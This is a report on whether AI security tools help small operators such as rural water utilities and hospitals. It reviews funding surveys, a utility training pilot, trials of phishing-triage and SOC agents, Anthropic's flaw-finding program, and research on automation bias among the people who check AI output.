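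A town that cannot pay for cyber defense might turn to its state. In September 2026 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and GDIT, a contractor that sells services to governments, published *The Expanding Cyber Perimeter*, a report on how states protect infrastructure. NASCIO's version describes the research as existing data plus interviews with state security chiefs, while GDIT's version describes a survey of technology and security chiefs across all 50 states. The respondents were state officials in both accounts.

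StateScoop reported that nearly 90% of the state chief information officers rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as a high concern. Of their budgets, 65% include money to protect infrastructure that state agencies run. Only 31% include money for local governments and special districts, the public bodies that often run a town's water, and 22% have no dedicated infrastructure security money. The 31% is a share of states, so it doesn't show how much a particular utility might get. In a state that funds only a few local projects, a utility serving 6,000 people may never hear about them.

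States are also short of money. Deloitte and NASCIO surveyed the security chiefs of all 50 states and two territories for a study released in April 2026. Only 22% reported a budget increase of 6% or more, down from 40% in 2024, and 16% reported cuts, according to MeriTalk SLG's coverage of the study. Just 26% were extremely or very confident that their state's information was protected, down from 48% in 2022 (Deloitte, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem*, 2026).

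The main federal source of cybersecurity funding for smaller governments has been the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. In November 2026, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee urged Congress to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Tisdale, who helped create the program, thinks it serves rural water utilities badly because recipients have to spend their own money first and claim it back later, and they compete for grants against towns with professional grant writers. Both requirements are harder to meet for the utilities that most need the grant.

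### A free course for water utilities

The Cyber Readiness Institute pilot, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the closest thing to a trial of free security help for small operators. Microsoft sponsored it, and a center at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was a partner. The pilot offered a course rather than an AI tool, but the course was free, was undemanding and required no security background, so it is a fair guide to what small utilities can take on.

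Each utility named one person to take the course. The lessons covered passwords and multifactor login, software updates, phishing, and safe storage and sharing of files. To finish, the person also had to list the utility's devices, write security policies and a plan for responding to an attack, and train the other employees. The Cyber Readiness Institute estimated the time at about an hour a week for six weeks, according to its *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report*. Most utilities could also have a free coach who met with them regularly.

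The institute hoped to enroll up to 200 utilities in its free six-week course. Its staff phoned more than 1,100, but only a handful started as a result. Most participants came through trade associations they already trusted. In total, 113 utilities submitted interest forms (the institute gives 161 in one place), 72 started and 43 finished, so about two in five of those that started did not finish, even though they had volunteered.

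Recruitment also seems to have fallen sharply. When the first phase ended in September 2024, 59 utilities had started and 35 had finished. The second phase was meant to support 150 more, but judging by the final totals, it added only 13 starters and eight finishers. The first phase may already have reached most of the willing utilities.

#### Did coaching help?

The pilot's most quoted result is that 76.7% of utilities with a coach completed the course, compared with 23.3% of those working at their own pace. Cybersecurity Dive reported rounded versions of these figures, and Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) says coached utilities were "significantly more likely" to finish.

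The completion rates cannot be right. Twelve of the 72 utilities that started had no coach, so 60 had one. If 76.7% of those 60 had finished, that would be 46 utilities, but only 43 finished in total. The other percentage is also impossible, because two finishers out of 12 would be 17% and three would be 25%.

The two percentages add up to exactly 100, as shares of a single group would. They almost certainly mean that 33 of the 43 finishers (76.7%) had a coach and 10 (23.3%) did not. If so, the completion rates look very different.

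| | Started | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a coach | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Self-paced | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| All | 72 | 43 | 60% |

The pilot gives no evidence that coaching raised completion, but it does not show that coaching lowered it either. Utilities chose whether to have a coach, and those that declined were probably more confident. For instance, one participant in the first phase already had a strong security background. With only 12 self-paced utilities, a difference this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten.

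The institute's earlier pilots provide some evidence that coaching helps participants finish. With coaches, 72% finished, compared with 11% and 41% in two pilots without them. The pilots involved different groups of organizations, so something other than coaching may explain part of the gap. A utility employee told the institute that she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach, which is easy to believe. Coaching may well help small utilities, but a fair test would assign coaches at random.

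#### What stopped them

The feedback survey asked why utilities might not act on what they had learned. The most common reason was a lack of security personnel (26 responses), followed by a lack of funding (24) and a lack of guidance on how to put security in place (13). The survey had 57 respondents, so nearly half named personnel if everyone answered the question, and some must have given more than one reason. There were more respondents than the 43 finishers, so either some utilities replied more than once or some respondents had not finished.

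The final account gives no reasons from the people who dropped out, and the interim report gives only a few. Those who told the institute they were leaving said they had no time, and one described a team "swamped with day-to-day operations". Many of those who finished took much longer than six weeks because they could spare an hour only every other week or once a month.

Lack of time was only part of the reason some utilities did not finish the course. The institute found that several people in the first phase stopped at 84% because a lesson headed "Congratulations" came at the start of the last module, so they thought they were done. Others could not find the workbook on the website or found it hard to use. A security professional would hardly notice these small faults, but each one probably kept some utilities from finishing.

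Utilities serving more than 10,000 people, about a third of the participants, completed the pilot at about the same rate as smaller ones. With around two dozen utilities in each size group, though, only a large difference would have been noticeable. More than 90% of respondents said they understood the basics better after the training, but nobody tested the most important outcome, whether their networks became harder to break into.

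An AI defense tool would ease the shortages of guidance, staff and money unequally. A language model can explain a setting or draft a policy at any hour, so it might supply much of the missing guidance. It could also do some of the work of the missing security staff, though how much depends on how well it performs and how closely people must check it. It would hardly ease the shortage of money, except where someone else pays for the tool.

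### What a free tool costs

The course required roughly six hours from a utility's designated person, plus time to write policies and train colleagues. A defense tool will likely require more time than that in its first month.

Someone first has to install the tool, which means putting software on each computer or attaching a sensor to the network, giving the tool an account with suitable permissions, and deciding who gets its alerts. In a plant, they may have to wait for a day when it is safe to touch the equipment. Tisdale adds that many rural utilities lack the broadband to run modern security tools, which would rule out any product that does its analysis on the vendor's servers.

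The tool then needs tuning. At first it will flag activity that is normal for this plant, such as the pump supplier's remote login every Tuesday or a backup program that reads every file at midnight, and a person has to mark it as harmless. Doing this well takes knowledge of both the computers and the plant, so the hypothetical utility has to get the contractor and the night operator on the phone together, and do so again whenever a supplier or a piece of equipment changes.

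Alerts arrive continuously, and staff have to handle the ones the tool cannot resolve. The hours this takes depend on the number of alerts and how carefully staff check the tool's decisions. If nobody has time, the utility records attacks but does not respond to them.

Free offers also end. The Texas pilot lasts six months. In July 2026 WaterISAC (2026) and the National Rural Water Association offered a year's free membership to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, which must then find the money or do without. The tool can also change in the meantime. A state security chief quoted by Smart Cities Dive complained that vendors were adding AI features to products already in use before anyone could assess the risks. And if the person who set up the tool is one of the many operators about to retire, nobody will be able to explain the software to the next one.

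At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, hiring a contractor for five hours a month would cost $6,000 a year, or a dollar for each of the utility's 6,000 customers. Many towns could afford that if someone made the case for it. Finding a contractor who has the time and knows enough about both alerts and pumps may be harder. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC similarly endorsed the view that small utilities need expertise as well as funding (Walker 2024, *Cyber Resilience*).

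Some operators will still save time overall. The hospital's IT staff could save hours from the first week if a tool sorted the suspicious emails they now check by hand. The water utility probably won't save time, because nobody there has ever read the security logs. Each alert adds work, though it may also be the first warning the utility has ever had.

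## How well do AI defense tools work when tested?

A tool that sorts suspicious emails saves time for the hospital's IT staff only if they can rely on its decisions. Researchers have tested AI defense tools in randomized trials, on recordings of simulated attacks, and in the daily work of security teams. Microsoft, which sells several of the tools, ran most of the randomized trials, and most participants in those trials were security professionals.

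### A trial on reported emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether a Microsoft agent helps analysts judge more quickly and accurately whether an email reported as phishing is malicious. Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts, about a quarter of them with less than a year's experience, and gave each 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The analysts could inspect screenshots, links and attachments, and they labeled each email malicious or harmless. Those who finished in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy.

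Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group of 52 had no AI and saw the emails in random order. Another 59 had a queue with the emails the agent had flagged as malicious at the top, but nobody told them an AI had sorted it. The other 56 had the same sorted queue and also saw the agent's verdict on each email, a short explanation, and figures for how often such verdicts are right. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of a sorted queue from the benefit of seeing the verdicts.

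The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails that supplied the queues. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because only 11 of the emails were malicious, and a tool that catches 80% of malicious emails would catch 11 in a row about one time in twelve. Since there were no errors to study, Bono planted two in each queue, a false "malicious" verdict on a harmless email and a false "harmless" verdict on a malicious one, each with an explanation that fitted the message. The planted errors lowered the agent's precision and recall to 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

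#### Speed

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless and people see only the rest, a practice Microsoft calls "resolve-benign". The analysts in the trial read their whole queues, so Bono calculated the effect of resolve-benign afterwards by combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the others.

By this calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Based on the trial's timings, an analyst without AI found one about every 25 minutes, and an analyst with the agent about every four. The paper labels its times as seconds, but they add up only if they are minutes. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With the planted errors and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure was 3.1.

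About four-fifths of the time saved came from not reading the emails the agent would have closed. Analysts who saw the verdicts but still read all 25 emails took about 50 minutes, compared with 57 minutes without AI, and chance could easily explain that difference. A hospital that rechecked every email the agent closed would therefore save hardly any time.

#### Accuracy

At a security conference in 2026, Microsoft (2026) cited "77% more accurate verdicts" from "independent" studies, although Bono works for the company. The 77% refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

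*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).*

The average F1 score rose from 0.53 without AI to 0.93 with an error-free agent under resolve-benign, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails, which lowered their precision to 42%. Their recall was 79%, compared with 88% with an error-free agent and 70% with an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails. The drop from 79% to 70% is not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this trial whether such an agent leaves recall unchanged or makes it noticeably worse.

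The analysts' decisions on individual emails show how the agent's errors affected them.

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | Labeled it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | Labeled it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly (planted) | Labeled it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly (planted) | Labeled it harmless | 46% | 17% |

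The planted false alarms misled both groups about equally. But 46% of the analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance.

Bono concludes that analysts check "malicious" verdicts properly and mostly agree with "harmless" ones, so there is little point in showing them the emails the agent has cleared. This is a reasonable argument about how to spend an analyst's time, but it overlooks the attacks that analysts still catch. More than half of the people who saw the false verdict disagreed with it, whereas under resolve-benign nobody has the chance to disagree. Suppose that employees report 100 malicious emails and the agent catches 80 of them. The trial's rates then give these results:

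| | Caught | Missed by a person | Closed by the agent, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Resolve-benign | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Verdicts shown, everything read | 81 | 19 | 0 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Bono created the planted misses from emails the agent had classified correctly, so most were recognizable as phishing. The emails a good agent actually misses will tend to be the convincing ones, which people miss too.

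An employee who reports a malicious email may stay suspicious of it if the IT staff never review the report, but may well open the attachment if the agent mistakenly closes the report as harmless (resolve-benign).

### Assistants for beginners and IT staff

Few small operators employ a security analyst, so trials on less specialized people are more relevant to them. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested Microsoft's Security Copilot on 149 people who had basic IT skills but did not need security knowledge to take part. Participants worked through a simulated ransomware attack and email fraud in Microsoft's security software, and answered questions about what the attackers' scripts did, what had happened and how to respond. A randomly chosen half could use Copilot. Microsoft then repeated the trial with 147 security professionals.

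| Average score out of 15 | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic IT skills | 7.15 | 9.67 | 26% |
| Security professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 23% |

Beginners with Copilot did about as well as the professionals, which is the most encouraging result here for a hospital with three IT staff. But they still lost more than a third of the points, and a wrong answer about how to respond could lead staff to reconnect an infected computer. Edelman and colleagues also warn that their tasks closely matched what Copilot can do. In the trial, someone had already picked out the suspicious script and asked what it did, whereas hospital staff would first have to notice the script themselves.

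The beginners were also poor judges of how much the assistant helped them. On average they thought it saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Part of the gap arose because many people without Copilot gave up and guessed, which took less time. Even so, customers' own estimates of time saved are weak evidence.

The trial closest to a small operator's daily work is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), also from Microsoft. IT administrators managed logins and devices and worked out how changes to security policies would affect users. Those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took about 30% less time. Much of the hospital IT staff's security work is similar, such as deciding who needs a second login step and which laptops may open patient records.

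Google tested how well a language model writes incident summaries, which an operator may need to explain an attack to its board or insurer. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Google's own analysts compared summaries of 50 real incidents. The model's unedited summaries left out important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. When analysts edited the model's draft, reviewers preferred the result to the original human summary 77% of the time. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is several generations old, so current models probably make fewer errors. In Microsoft's trials, people who used the assistant scored much higher on written summaries, but the grading did not penalize invented facts.

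### Agents that investigate alone

An agent that works alone has to be accurate because no one corrects its work. Results from 2026 range from very good to alarming, and much of the difference comes from how the agent is designed.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed the logs of a four-day simulated attack on a company network. (A SOC, or security operations center, is a team that watches for attacks.) They gave agents 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them from the attack. An agent could search the logs for related activity and then had to close the alert or pass it to a person. The researchers, from two American universities and Google, tested five common agent designs, all using the same language model, GPT-4.1.

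All five designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, did best. Designs that searched for longer, took a vote among several attempts or reviewed their own conclusions cost more and did worse. One design's self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

A likely cause, based on their records, is that the agents usually closed an alert when their searches found nothing, even though they may have looked in the wrong place. One design closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which it found no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which it found some.

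Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent that has to justify closing an alert. One component gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second, which cannot see the reasoning behind the verdict, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third makes the decision, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to send it to a person. On the same alerts, this agent missed 7 of the 225 (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Each alert cost about 11 cents to investigate, so the hospital's 1,000 alerts a month would cost about $110.

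The new design's score depends heavily on the kind of alert. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two early steps, in which the attacker scanned a website for hidden pages and known weaknesses. The agent caught 217 of those 220 alerts but only one of the other five, which included both alerts from the attacker's attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to calculate a rate, but an operator would most want to know about those later steps. One attack sets off many alerts, though, and a person needs to see only one or two to start investigating, so missing 40% of the alerts doesn't mean missing 40% of the attacks.

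The choice of language model mattered just as much. On a sample of 300 alerts, the same design caught 93% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but only 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, another of similar size. Some much larger models did worse than Qwen. A small operator usually cannot tell which model a product uses, or whether the vendor has changed it since the last test.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a similar success rate for a different agent, which caught 97.1% of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. It gives ranges of 85–90% and 70–80% for human analysts, but these come from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. About 60% of the test cases were real attacks, a far higher share than any operator would see. At these rates, if 10 of the rural hospital's 1,000 monthly alerts were real, the agent would catch about 10 attacks but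 fail to reject about 263 false alarms.

| | Real alerts missed, of 10 | False alarms for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Best common design (Tsegai and colleagues) | 4 | 1 |
| Redesigned agent (Tsegai and colleagues) | 0.3 | 12 |
| Agent in *SIR-Bench* | 0.3 | about 260 |
| Human analysts, as estimated in *SIR-Bench* | 1 to 1.5 | 200 to 300 |

These agents worked on different alerts, so the table can't be used to rank them. But of two tools that both catch 97% of attacks, one could give the hospital a dozen false alarms a month and the other eight or nine a day. A vendor that quotes only the share of attacks caught leaves out the false alarm rate, which is what the staff most need to know.

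### Tools in daily use

Studying teams during their ordinary work captures interruptions and odd local systems that a trial leaves out, but makes it harder to tell what the tool caused. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono and two colleagues compared the change in how long organizations took to resolve security incidents after adopting Security Copilot with the change at organizations without it. They found that adoption was associated with a 30% shorter average time. They do not claim that Copilot caused all of the reduction, because an organization adopting it may also be hiring people or replacing other software in the same months. The study's measure also covers only speed, and a team can resolve an incident quickly by wrongly dismissing it as harmless.

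Microsoft's closest example to the rural hospital is St. Luke's University Health Network, where it says the phishing agent saves security analysts more than 200 hours a month, or more than one full-time job. To spend that much time on reported emails, St. Luke's must receive far more of them than a rural hospital does, and it has analysts to review them. Microsoft did not say how the hours were measured or how many malicious emails the agent closed.

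*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study conducted without a vendor and funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Navy's research office. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security team and built an assistant that gathers the evidence on an alert and drafts a report. It could look things up in the team's systems but not change anything. Over three months in 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

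The analysts kept at least part of the draft in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about a service that connects a private computer to the internet. This is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, but the assistant had no way to look that up.

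The study estimates that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate relies on the analysts' own guesses about how long the work takes by hand, and beginners in Microsoft's trial got such guesses wrong by a factor of seven. One analyst's typical alert took 20.6 minutes with the assistant, but the same analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert without it. The clock also ran through interruptions, so the actual time with the assistant may have been shorter. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the error rate is unknown. The study did record one case in which the assistant made up a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where it came from.

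Analysts hardly used the assistant in the first four weeks. They started using it when the researchers added screenshots of each source it had consulted, which let them check claims at a glance. This suggests that small operators could look for a product that shows its sources in the same way. The rest of the project would be hard to copy, since few town utilities could keep two researchers on staff for a year to build a tool around their own routines.

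### What practitioners say

Surveys reach many more workplaces than field studies, but they collect opinions. The SANS Institute surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, 78% use AI in their security work, up from about half the year before, and 63% see significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Respondents complained of false alarms, trouble spotting new kinds of attack, and confident but wrong answers. Two-thirds said that AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year.

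These percentages are not error rates. The two-thirds would include someone who caught one bad answer in a thousand uses, but not someone who followed bad advice without noticing. The survey is more useful for showing that professionals are fairly comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank software flaws, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. An agent that closes alerts by itself has to judge whether an attack is real.

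Another SANS paper, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), notes that many organizations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. The hypothetical water utility investigates none of its alerts, so an imperfect tool there would replace no investigation at all.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI tools now find many flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each program, and publishes a running count.

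| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

By Anthropic's (2026) count of 629 fixes, maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with 15 new ones between early September and early November, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure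 of fixes. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

Fixes lag because people have to check each finding, and Anthropic says this review limits how many flaws it can report. The 94.2% confirmed share covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic has also sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, many of whom had asked for them. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, examined 34 such reports and found that 19 described no security flaw, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

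A maintainer's fix doesn't protect a small operator until it is installed on the operator's equipment. One of the repaired programs, open62541, is code that manufacturers build into industrial equipment so that devices can exchange data. If a water utility has a device containing it, the manufacturer has to put the corrected code into its product, test it and release an update. The utility then has to learn that the update exists, and its contractor has to install it. Anthropic cautions that a released fix may not be widely installed.

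Until the contractor installs it, the update may leave the utility worse off than before anyone found the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the weakness, which remains in every copy that nobody has updated. Poireault's magazine reported in October 2026, citing the credit-rating company Moody's, that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Updates are also getting larger. According to Anthropic, one release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. The hospital's three IT staff have no more time to install them than they had last year.

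Attackers ignore most flaws, which limits the danger. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. A small operator that installs the few urgent updates quickly can let many of the others wait. A tool that reliably identified the urgent updates would help such an operator more than one that found new flaws.

### Do the results apply to small operators?

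The rural hospital can learn most from these tests because its staff already deal with reported emails, logins and laptops, and Microsoft has tested its tools on people with similar skills. Suppose that employees report 100 emails a week, 12 of them malicious. At the speeds in Bono's trial, the staff would need nearly four hours to read them all, but about half an hour to read only the dozen or so that the agent flags. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, the hospital would miss three or four a week, compared with two or three if the staff read everything. Saving three hours a week matters a lot to a staff of three, and they might reasonably accept that trade, especially if they now leave half the reports unread.

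Some of those numbers would change in a real hospital. The trial's emails went to Microsoft employees, whereas a hospital's ordinary mail includes messages from labs, insurers and suppliers that can look a lot like phishing. The researchers also told the analysts how accurate the agent was, which a hospital would have to find out for itself. And the trial tested paid volunteers in one session of about an hour, so it gives little evidence of how carefully people would check the agent's verdicts after a long run of correct ones.

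There is much less evidence for the water utility. An agent that investigates alerts needs logs to search, and a small utility may keep few or none. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents usually closed an attack alert when their searches found nothing, so a poorly connected tool at a small plant might dismiss real attacks because it has too few records to search. The utility may also be less able to catch the tool's mistakes. Analysts in the university study could overrule the assistant because they knew what was normal on their network, but at the utility that knowledge is split between the contractor and the night operator.

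The trials compared the tools with trained analysts, but a tool can perform worse than they do and still help a utility where nobody reads the logs. Even an agent that misses 40% of attack alerts would catch some that would otherwise go unseen. The benefit depends on staff not taking a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong. This reasoning also leaves out the harm from tools that disrupt the plant by mistake.

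Current tools probably perform better than these tests suggest, because the tests are old. Microsoft ran the beginners' trial in 2023, Google's analysts judged a 2024 model, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Newer models should reason better about the evidence they are given, but they will still lack logs that a utility never kept and information about which modem the pump supplier installed.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of an AI defense agent in a small water utility or a rural hospital, and none of these trials involved operational technology. The simulated attacks were on office networks, websites and email, whereas the July 2026 attackers often reached water systems' controllers through cellular modems. If the companies in the Texas pilot publish the attacks they missed as well as those they caught, the pilot could show whether a tool would notice a changed address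 on a pump controller and how often it would mistake a supplier's routine maintenance for an attack.

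## Can a small staff catch the tool's mistakes?

Nearly every tool in those tests made mistakes, so an operator that adopts one needs somebody who can notice them. That would be one of the three IT staff at the rural hospital, working between other jobs, or a contractor at the water utility who also looks after everything else. For decades, psychologists have studied people who supervise mostly reliable machines, first in factories and cockpits and lately with AI, and many of their findings are discouraging for a small staff.

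### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants that mostly run themselves. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operators, who also have to check that the automatic system is working. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that people are badly suited to this monitoring. Studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

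An operator installs an AI defense tool because it reads logs faster than the staff can. Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine makes decisions faster than people can check each one, they can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. To do that, they need some idea of what is acceptable, and the night operator at the water plant does not have one for logins.

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the problem. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant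 routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine missed.

The routine's constant reliability seems to have made participants less watchful, so a tool may not need to be excellent to have this effect. Their workload mattered too. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. A professional analyst who reads alerts all day is a little like these participants. The hospital's IT staff, who would read alerts between resetting passwords and repairing scanners, are more like the participants who also had to fly the plane. Trials on analysts may therefore overstate how well a small staff would catch errors.

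Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If they are right, a hospital cannot solve the problem by telling staff to be careful or by having two people sign off on each decision.

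Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of a failure. Organizations tend to respond to over-reliance with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes. For example, a person may fail to react to a danger simply because the computer raised no alarm. The water utility's staff have no other source of information about attacks, so without an alarm they could only investigate at random.

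### Reviewing an AI's suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI written largely for policymakers, concludes that automation bias persists with the new tools. One of its main examples is *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), an experiment with 2,784 American crowdworkers. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as coming from an AI but had prepared them themselves to control the errors. Four of the seven scored tables came with a wrong figure, and participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly.

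They caught 82% of the numerical typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules on which emissions count, although those rules were on every screen. Many of a security tool's missed attacks will resemble the rule errors. For example, if a tool closes an alert about a remote login as supplier maintenance, every detail in its summary may be accurate, and only someone who knows that the supplier never works on Sundays would notice the mistake.

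The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that participants corrected fewer errors when it took extra effort. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The second result conflicts with other research in the report showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it.

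People who liked AI and automation missed more errors than skeptics did, though the skeptics also rejected more correct figures. An operator with more than one employee available might therefore have the most skeptical one check the tool's output.

Security students sometimes distrust AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight threat reports from the Dutch government's cybersecurity center and varied whether the recommendation seemed to come from a human expert or an AI. Students tended to disagree with the recommendation when they thought an AI had written it. Students with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with the recommendation. Distrust can also lead people to miss an attack because they dismiss a correct warning.

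Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working without AI with 10 who could use any language model. The students with AI did better on routine questions. For example, 88% of them recognized a harmless email as harmless, compared with 18% of the others. When matching defenses to threats, a harder task, they often chose redundancy, or keeping spare systems, for threats it does little to stop. Pekaric and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. The groups were small and differed in age, so the pattern could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that people follow an AI most readily where they know least.

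How much people trust a tool also depends on how it presents its results. In simulated alert work, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push people toward over-reliance or persistent skepticism. Vendors can change both in an update, so staff who have learned roughly how far to trust a tool may have to learn it again.

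### Experts doing their own job

Some studies of experts find little automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI made them considerably more accurate overall. They did worse after seeing its answer in only 32 readings (0.6%), and in 12 of those (0.2% of all readings) they had clearly adopted the AI's mistake.

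These percentages are based on all of the roughly 5,300 readings, and in most of those the AI gave the pathologists no wrong answer to follow. The 12 cases would be about one in 20 of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 5% of readings, and nearly one in four if it was wrong in only 1%. A low rate of harm may therefore mean that the experts resisted bad advice, or that they seldom received any.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI tools that help people analyze data. Nine found automation bias and four did not, and the bias was weak or absent among experts doing their own tasks. One likely reason is that experts can often decide from the raw data, as a doctor can from a patient's records, so they depend less on the AI's explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche criticize many researchers for testing people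 who would never use the tool, on tasks without context.

Their conclusion seems to conflict with that of Parasuraman and Manzey, who found bias in experts too. Both could be right if expertise protects people mainly when they have time to look at the evidence themselves. At the water utility, the night operator knows pumps and the contractor knows computers, so each could catch some of the tool's errors. Judging an alert about an unfamiliar program reading a pump controller takes both kinds of knowledge, but at 2 a.m. only the operator is there.

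The university field study by Banstola and colleagues comes closest to showing how experienced security staff behave at work. Managers gave the AI assistant only to analysts they considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the chance that someone would miss its errors. The analysts settled on a milder verdict in 8 of the 30 cases where the assistant labeled an alert malicious, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts.

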